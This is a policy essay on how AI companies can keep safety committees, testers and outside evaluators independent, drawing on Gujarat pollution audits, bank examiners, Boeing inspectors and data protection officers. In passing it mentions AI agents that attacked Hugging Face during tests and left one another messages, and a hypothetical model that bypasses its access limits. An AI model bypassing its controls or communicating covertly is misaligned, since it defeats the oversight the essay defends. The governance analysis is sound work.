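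Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A limit on how often a model bypasses its access controls would not have caught OpenAI's agents leaving one another messages. Managers may also assume that a model is safe because it meets the thresholds, so the committee still needs the power to stop a release for reasons the thresholds don't cover.

The case for giving the committee its own lawyer and staff rests on examples, and none of these studies tests it. If members can be removed only for cause, an employer has a reason to look for misconduct. Trump has been trying to dismiss another Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, but courts have so far blocked him. Her lawyers called the White House committee set up to investigate "demonstrably biased," according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). A safety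 committee member who faced a similar accusation would need a lawyer who does not take instructions from the company. Staff would help with the more ordinary problem that managers tend to present only one option. An analyst who works for the committee could find out whether the company can release the model in March with its access to other computers switched off. That might save most of the $400 million and spare the committee an argument.

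The evidence on choosing members whose careers don't depend on the AI industry is mixed. Powell wanted nothing more from Trump, while Burns stood to gain a second term from Nixon, and American appeals judges lean toward the president when they might be promoted. The Chinese directors show that ambition can also encourage independence, but only if future employers value independence and can see who has it. A retired aircraft accident investigator or a tenured professor has less to fear from AI companies, but may need months to learn what an engineer from a competitor already knows. The company could appoint both kinds of member and publish dissents after the model is released, so that members who want a reputation for independence can earn one.

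## Who should pay and choose outside evaluators?

The hypothetical company cannot dismiss an outside evaluator, but it can stop hiring one. Suppose it pays a testing firm $6 million a year, 30 percent of the firm's income, to examine each new model before release. In February the firm's testers confirm the fault that leads to the eight-week delay. The company pays every invoice on time, but in December it gives the next year's work to another testing firm. No rule prevents this or requires the company to explain its decision.

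An evaluator who takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. The developer decides whether evaluators get the finished model or an earlier version, whether they have four weeks or four days, and whether they can read the model's written reasoning. After an embarrassing report, the developer can allow less time for the next evaluation. A nonprofit may also rely on the developer for free computing time that it could not afford to buy.

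AI evaluators are unusually exposed to pressure from clients because they have so few possible customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of businesses, but a testing firm that loses one of these labs loses about a fifth of its market, and the other labs will probably hear why.

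### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to hire and pay evaluators comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure what the plant released into the air and water. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose the certificate for a false report.

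Hardly anyone believed the audit results. Auditors and plant managers said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things:

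1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

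The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with actual chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, and most of their readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent of the same plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent.

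Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen it than at plants that had. So the difference can't be due to one system using more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom punished a plant severely for exceeding a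 limit slightly, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each one separately would have taken many more plants. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would work alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose the auditor, they would choose a lenient one. If a lottery chose the auditor but nobody repeated the readings, the plant could offer the auditor a bribe. Neither change would help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that the payments mattered. But they began everywhere in the new system at once, so something else that changed that season could have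 caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that two years may be too short a test, since the people who repeat the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

Part of the design would transfer well to AI. A second team can run the same test on the same model and count how often the model bypasses its access limits, much as a second team can take another reading at the same chimney. But whether a company's safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgment, and two careful evaluators may honestly disagree. If their pay depended on matching each other, each would learn to give the answer they expected from the other. Paying for accuracy therefore suits counts and measurements much better than overall verdicts.

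### Letting developers choose

Most current plans for AI let the developer choose its evaluator, as Gujarat's old system let the plant choose its auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called that requirement the main difference between the Illinois measure and similar ones in California and New York. Gujarat's auditors were officially independent too, so how much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats the work.

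The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules. Under the text introduced in July, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the results. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised that text.

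The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." It would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company followed its own rules. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could halt the model.

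| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Rule on pay | Who repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Plant and auditor agree a price | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat's experiment | A lottery | A central pool | Flat fee, then more for accuracy | Engineering colleges, for a random fifth of readings |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | Fee may not depend on results | Nobody, as a rule |
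| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from those with a license | The developer | Regulator to write conflict-of-interest rules | Another assessment, if the regulator orders one |

Banning fees that depend on results still leaves evaluators dependent on the developer, which can read this year's report before deciding whom to hire next year. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers does not stop a developer from replacing one after a harsh report, though the regulator might add such a rule. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress has the same weakness. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged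 that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but the two are similar on evaluators' fees.

The FRONTIER Act does better on access. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and the verifier would have to describe any important restriction in its report. The yearly auditors would have a similar right, but the developer could restrict their note-taking or forbid them to copy documents. An auditor who has to rely on memory is at a disadvantage when the company disputes what a document said.

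### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies know less about advanced models than the companies do, and that rules written this year may be useless next year. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Several verifiers could try different tests, and the better methods would spread.

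Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that the government should still decide how safe a model must be and when to halt it, but private testers should establish the facts. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, and wrote just after the Supreme Court ended removal protection for the heads of most federal regulators. Freedman's argument is that testers who are good at finding risks would keep their work whoever was president, and those who lost their independence would lose their accreditation. If one administration ignored a finding, a state or the public could still act on it.

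The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, which gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Some of the schemes it describes would also give developers more reason to look for a verifier who will certify them, because the certificate would carry a legal benefit. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have let certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits.

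The evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there competed hard, which drove the price below the cost of taking the measurements. Competition gives customers more of what they want, so verifiers who compete for developers' business will partly compete on leniency. Freedman's argument is a good reason to have several verifiers, but not to let developers choose among them.

Licensing might restrain lenient verifiers. Fathom points out that the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's license if its work proves unsound. But the regulator has to notice the bad work first, and a verifier that had approved the invented company's faulty model would probably have kept a clean record. Gujarat could revoke an auditor's certificate, but few auditors had much reason to fear losing it until someone started repeating their readings. The bill also lets the regulator order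 a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. If the regulator did this for a random share of findings every year, rather than only after an alarm, the system would be close to Gujarat's repeat checks.

The bill also protects a lenient verifier from lawsuits better than a strict one. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except if its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some immunity is probably necessary, because a claim for $50 billion would bankrupt any testing firm. But the clause does not appear to cover a developer's lawsuit over sales lost because of a mistaken warning. A verifier worried about being sued would therefore be safer approving the model. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to warnings given in good faith.

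### Insurance, government testers or a lottery

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. The larger the policy, the stronger the insurer's reason to find the fault in the invented company's model. With cover of $1 billion, a 2 percent chance of an accident costs the insurer $20 million on average. The insurer might raise the premium by that much if the company released the model in March, but the company would pay it to avoid losing $400 million in sales. Delaying the release would be worthwhile only if the policy covered at least $20 billion, since 2 percent of that is $400 million. Insurers may be unwilling to sell that much cover for a kind of accident that has never happened.

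Government testers don't depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. It would be more independent of developers, but a president could pressure all the testers at once.

A lottery would weaken both the developer's influence and the government's. In one version, all large developers pay a levy into a pool, and the regulator draws an evaluator for each by lot from a list of qualified firms. A second firm repeats a random fifth of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, and three years would probably suit AI. If doing the work properly doubled the invented company's bill to $12 million and the repeat tests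 added $2 million, the $14 million total would be 3.5 percent of what the eight-week delay cost.

Choosing evaluators by lottery is difficult because few firms can do the work. If only three qualify and one employs several of the developer's former engineers, the lottery is between the other two. The regulator would also have to keep unqualified firms off the list without using that power to remove strict ones.

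### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds its Oversight Board, an outside body, but has tried to protect the board's money by putting it in an irrevocable trust. The company, then called Facebook, put in $130 million in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members and staff. Under the board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case.

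Meta has agreed to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure counts a small change of wording the same as an expensive new system, and "in part" can mean anything from minor to nearly complete adoption.

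Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause and published reasons. But obeying the board's binding decisions has cost Meta little. One recent decision, for example, reversed its removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Meta's compliance with such orders is weak evidence that an AI company would accept one that cost it $400 million. Meta has also decided larger questions itself. A founding member of the board, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, criticized the company's retreat from content moderation but could not stop it.

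Meta is still the only contributor to the trust. The founding member calls this a vulnerability, but says it has not compromised the board's independence. An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. A board with six years of funding has little to fear in the first year, but by the fifth it needs another gift, which puts its members in much the same position as a judge shortly before an election. Meta could reduce this pressure by topping up the trust every year so that it always held, say, five years of funding. If Meta stopped paying, the board would have five years to find other money or criticize the company freely.

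The founding member would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into. No single company could then cut off the overseer's funding. The companies might still all want a more lenient overseer, so contributions would have to be compulsory, and someone other than the contributors would have to set the amount.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see much more than those who test a finished model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so an evaluator who arrived just before a release would have come too late. An evaluator already working inside the company might have heard about the crashed server in July and asked why the tests were starting again.

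Anthropic has said it will accept evaluators inside the company. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Act's sponsors released an outline in November and were still asking experts for comments on the planned text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

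Banks have had resident examiners for much longer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks, and they may spend years at the same one. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's confidential 2009 report, based largely on interviews with staff, described examiners who deferred to the bankers they supervised and relied on them for information. One person said this had begun within three weeks of their arrival at a bank. Beim also found that New York Fed employees were afraid to contradict their superiors.

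The New York Fed later hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, examiners discussed a deal that the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman thought was legal but shady. After they questioned the bank about it, one examiner worried that pressing harder would discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals.

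Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after about seven months. It said it fired her because of her performance, and it rejected her account. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her claim, so no court decided why she was fired.

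This evidence is only suggestive. Beim was looking for the causes of a failure that everyone already knew about, and Segarra chose what to record. Nobody compared resident examiners with similar ones who worked elsewhere and visited, and visitors might have missed even more. But the examiners' deference is striking because Goldman neither paid them nor could dismiss them. Boeing, by contrast, pays the salaries of the delegated inspectors who certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. A central pool like Gujarat's would not have helped the New York Fed, because the Fed's examiners wanted the bankers to keep talking to them and needed the approval of superiors who wanted the same thing.

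An AI company's resident evaluators would face both pressures, so it makes sense to have different people collect the facts and judge them. The invented company might have two residents who attend meetings, read test results and send their findings to a team in another city. That team, which has no social contact with the head of product, decides whether to object. The residents' superiors may add a disagreement to a finding but may not edit it. Under that rule, Segarra's conclusion about Goldman would have stayed on file regardless of what her managers thought.

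The residents should also leave before they become too attached to the company. But if they need six months to learn its systems and leave after eighteen, they spend a third of their stay learning. Overlapping two residents' stays would at least mean that one of them always knew the systems.

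## How can safety staff be protected from their own managers?

A safety committee can stop a dangerous release only if somebody tells it about the danger. Suppose testers at the hypothetical company find in February that the model bypasses its access limits in 9 of every 1,000 runs. Their manager, who has promised the product team a March release, tells them to call the result "preliminary" and move the figures to an appendix. The committee reads the summary, sees nothing alarming and approves the release. The company could not have dismissed the committee's members for delaying the release, but they didn't know they had a reason to delay it.

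### From a test result to the board

At OpenAI, test results reach the board through people whom the chief executive appoints. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out the route, and the version in force dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way, but Stokel-Walker still described the same chain of decisions in November. It has five steps:

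1. Staff test the model before release and put the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything else that affects how to read them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
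4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse it.

One threshold is reached when a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the hypothetical $50 billion accident would probably be too small to fall under it.

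| Step | Who acts | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reports | Research and safety staff | Managers | Managers |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group and its chair | The chief executive or a designee | The framework gives no protection, so presumably the same people |
| Decision | Chief executive or a designee | Directors of the business | Directors of the business |
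| Review | SSC | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The OpenAI Foundation's board |

The Foundation appoints the directors of the business, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive chooses the Safety Advisory Group. Reports of problems have to go back up through the same people. The SSC can require reports, but it gets them from management, and OpenAI has said that company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations of major models. If a serious risk develops suddenly, the Safety Advisory Group's chair is supposed to coordinate with the chief executive, and the emergency procedure does not mention the SSC.

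The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This requirement makes sense when two safeguards work equally well, but a manager who dislikes a delay could also quote it to object to the delay.

The Safety Advisory Group also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to make them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run in late August without adding such safeguards to the framework. OpenAI had described new measures, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and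 may have judged them sufficient. Outsiders don't know what the Safety Advisory Group advised.

Employees can bypass their managers in two ways. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and they can report suspected breaches under a company policy on raising concerns. Both depend on somebody already suspecting a problem.

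### What safety staff have complained about

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 after disagreements with the company's leaders. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, OpenAI announced the first version of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with Altman as a member.

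OpenAI had dismissed another member of that team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a month earlier. Aschenbrenner says he had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, that he received a formal warning for it, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. He says this was a harmless planning document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

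Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said that she had resigned and that the paper had ignored too much relevant research.

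The motive behind both departures is disputed, and as far as is publicly known, no court or arbitrator has ruled on either. Aschenbrenner's account, if true, is more worrying for a board, because a board that depends on management for information needs employees to write to it directly, and few will do so after seeing a colleague punished for it.

### Caputo's proposal

Caputo argued in 2024 that an AI company needs independent overseers among its staff as well as on its board. If OpenAI's testers thought a risk was real and the Safety Advisory Group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing, and the board might never look further. Caputo therefore proposed giving both the group and its testers protection from removal, board-approved appointments and separate funds.

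OpenAI has since moved slightly the other way. When Caputo wrote, the chief executive was supposed to consult the board about who joined the group, but the current framework doesn't mention consultation.

Board approval of the head of testing would be fairly weak protection by itself. The directors could reject a bad candidate, but the chief executive would choose the next one, and part-time directors are unlikely to reject three in a row. The invented company would do better to let its safety committee choose the head of testing.

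A separate fund for the testing team would be cheap compared with a delayed release. If the team costs $20 million a year, setting aside three years of funding takes $60 million, or 15 percent of the sales lost to the eight-week delay. The fund also has to cover computing power. Otherwise managers could prevent the team from running tests without cutting its staff.

Caputo concedes that protected safety staff would cause friction. Executives would find it harder to act quickly, which lawyers call a loss of "energy in the executive," and money spent on safety could not go toward delivering the benefits of AI. American courts were already turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons. Caputo answers that there is more reason to insulate safety staff from an AI company's managers than to insulate agencies from a president, because a president is at least supposed to serve the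 public, while the managers also have to make a profit.

That is a good argument for independence, but it doesn't show that protection from removal would work inside a company. Companies in other industries have employed protected or semi-protected staff for years, and their experience is a better guide.

### Europe's data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on privacy law and checks whether the organization follows it. Like the Safety Advisory Group, the officer cannot block anything. Article 38(3) bars organizations from instructing officers on how to do their job and from dismissing or penalizing them for doing it. Officers report directly to the highest level of management.

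German law gives officers stronger protection. A company that must appoint an officer can dismiss that person only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the job without notice, and any other dismissal is void. The protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the German rule in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice because it was reorganizing and planned to outsource its legal and data protection work. German courts ruled the dismissal invalid because a reorganization was not a serious enough reason. The company appealed, and the German labor court asked the CJEU whether a country may protect officers so strongly.

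The EU's Court of Justice held that member states may give data protection officers more protection from dismissal than EU law does, because the EU rule forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's work and does not govern the rest of the employment relationship. But member states may not force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly.

The difference matters because a company can usually describe a dismissal as a reorganization. Under the European rule alone, an officer who loses a post that way has to show that the decision was made because of their work, while under the German rule the motive is irrelevant. However, the German rule may require companies to keep people they no longer need, and some German lawyers have argued that this puts companies under economic pressure to retain an officer for the long term.

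Even the German rule protects only one person. Constantin's main concern about the disputed reorganization of OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks was that no single team had the whole picture any more. A rule like Germany's would have kept the head of such a team in their job, but would not have stopped managers from transferring the analysts.

The second case concerned whether protection can go too far. The officer at X-FAB, a German chipmaker, also chaired the works council, which represents employees. In December 2017 the company dismissed him as data protection officer at the request of the state's privacy regulator, and it later argued that the two roles conflicted. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU again accepted the German rule, but held that it could not keep an officer in post if a conflict of interests prevented them from working independently. Such a conflict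 can exist if the officer also helps decide why and how the company uses personal data. The German labor court then ruled for X-FAB.

This limit would matter at OpenAI, which describes its Safety Advisory Group as a "cross-functional" group of company leaders. A member who runs the team that trained a model would be judging that team's work. If OpenAI gave members German-style protection without a rule on conflicts of interest, they could be very hard to remove.

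A majority of the data protection officers questioned in an investigation by 25 national regulators said they could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The regulators' report, the EDPB's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), also covered officers who had too few resources, conflicts of interest or no line to top management, according to IAPP. These findings are mainly based on officers' own answers, and an officer under pressure from an employer might hesitate to admit it to a regulator.

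Courts do not always award a dismissed officer much. Chambers described a Brussels case that an employer lost because it could not prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the officer's role. Neither European nor Belgian law set specific compensation, so the court awarded the three months' salary that the officer had asked for. A tester at the invented company who earns $300,000 a year would get $75,000, which would not deter managers who stood to lose $400 million.

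Germany's strict rule on dismissal may soon stop protecting many data protection officers, even if the rule itself doesn't change. It covers only officers whom companies are legally required to appoint, and in December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to drop the national requirement and rely on the narrower European one. The officers' professional association, BvD, objected in *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) that companies would keep the same legal duties and pay more for legal advice.

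### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether Boeing aircraft meet safety rules. These employees resemble AI testers more closely than privacy officers do, because they can withhold an approval their colleagues need to meet a deadline.

In 2016, while developing the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed employees who had formal authority from a government agency. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Transportation Committee included the figures in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two crashes had killed 346 people. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, and the survey doesn't show how many gave in to it. Still, some employees reported pressure despite having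 government authority, which AI testers lack.

The House report also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when flight-control software activated by mistake, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. That software later played a central part in both crashes. At least four of the delegated employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. They may have kept quiet because of pressure, or because they thought Boeing had dealt with the problem.

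Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each person Boeing selects, and it assigns its own specialists to advise them. The act makes it illegal for a supervisor to interfere with the selected person's work, for example by making threats or assigning conflicting duties, and supervisors who do so face fines.

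The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganized how it managed these employees, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides whom the company lays off first.

Caputo's proposal has the same gap. Even if the invented company promised never to dismiss testers for a safety finding, a manager could still cut a tester's bonus from $90,000 to $30,000 and give "poor collaboration" as the reason. The tester, and anyone else who heard about it, would find that hard to challenge. Testers' pay, layoffs and dismissals should therefore all require the safety committee's approval.

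### Bank risk officers

Banks employ chief risk officers to limit how much the rest of the bank can lose. After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers could check whether banks with stronger risk officers had done better.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about 70 large American banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. The score also included the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst days.

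*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to these results or associated with worse ones.

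A cautious board might both promote its risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer's status would explain little of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by following the same banks from 1995 to 2010 and allowing for permanent differences between them. They found that a higher score in one year was followed by lower risk in the next. But a bank's attitude to risk can change when it gets a new chief executive, and that could affect both the score and the bank's risk.

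The two studies suggest that a risk officer's rank and reporting line matter, and an AI company can change both without a new law. Neither study measured protection from dismissal. High pay signals to others that the officer is important, but it also gives the officer more to lose.

### Internal auditors

Internal auditors check their company's accounts, controls and operations. The head of internal audit usually reports to a committee of the board on audit findings, and to an executive on everyday matters such as budgets. On paper, this gives auditors the direct access to the board that safety staff at OpenAI lack.

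Executives still interfere with internal audits. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Miller and Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. About 55 percent said somebody had told them at least once to leave out or significantly change an important finding, and 17 percent said this had happened three or more times. Almost half had been told not to audit an area they considered high-risk.

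These figures cover whole careers and don't show how many auditors complied, and some of the requests may have been reasonable corrections. But they make it hard to believe that a reporting line to the board is enough by itself, because an executive can act before the report arrives. Stopping an audit is also safer for the executive than changing its findings, because it leaves no findings for anyone to ask about.

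The invented company could apply this to its testers with a few rules:

- The testers send each report to the safety committee and to their managers at the same moment. Managers can attach comments but cannot edit it.
- The head of testing gives the committee a list of the tests that the team wanted to run and did not, with the reasons.
- The committee meets the head of testing without managers before every major release.
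- Only the committee can appoint or dismiss the head of testing.

Under these rules, the manager in February could still argue that 9 failures in 1,000 runs was preliminary, but the committee would see the number first. The committee would also receive many unimportant reports. Part-time members who get 40 pages a week will soon stop reading them, which is another reason to give the committee its own analyst.

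If testers report directly to the committee, managers can't first correct the mistakes they often catch in drafts, and a false alarm may cause a week of unnecessary meetings. The company could reduce this risk by giving managers two days to comment before the committee meets, as long as the committee already has the tester's original draft.

### What whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a violation of the act, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more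 than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law is fairly generous to employees who sue. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. That would help an employee in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where the two sides disagree about why he was fired. Employees who win can recover their legal fees, and a court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

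But its coverage is narrow. An engineer who maintains servers and notices AI agents leaving one another messages might not qualify, because assessing risk is not part of the job. Other California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a dangerous release may be legal. The testers at the invented company would qualify, and a $50 billion accident is far above the threshold, but a court might have to decide whether a 2 percent chance of one is "substantial."

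The larger problem is that whistleblower law applies only after someone has noticed a danger, decided to report it and suffered for doing so. A lawsuit, like a claim over a broken for-cause clause, would probably end long after the invented company had released the model. The law also does little for an employee who softens a report to avoid trouble, since that employee has disclosed nothing.

The prospect of a lawsuit may deter some managers early on. The internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to set up, through which covered employees can report a danger anonymously, could also help early. The developer must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. But if the invented company shares them at the end of March, a tester's report from February might reach the directors after the model is already on sale. The company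 could avoid this by sending any report about an unreleased model to the safety committee within two days and holding the release until the committee has answered it.

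## Can an AI company bind its owners and founders?

Even if the hypothetical company's managers kept every promise in the draft clause protecting the safety committee's chair, the chair could be removed within a week, because the company's shareholders did not sign the clause. If the chair is also a director, shareholders may be able to vote them out, depending on the law of the state where the company is registered. That state is Delaware for OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies.

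### What Delaware lets shareholders do

Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director "with or without cause." The main exception is for a classified board, whose directors stand for election in staggered groups, usually a third each year. Shareholders can remove those directors only for cause, unless the company's charter allows removal without it.

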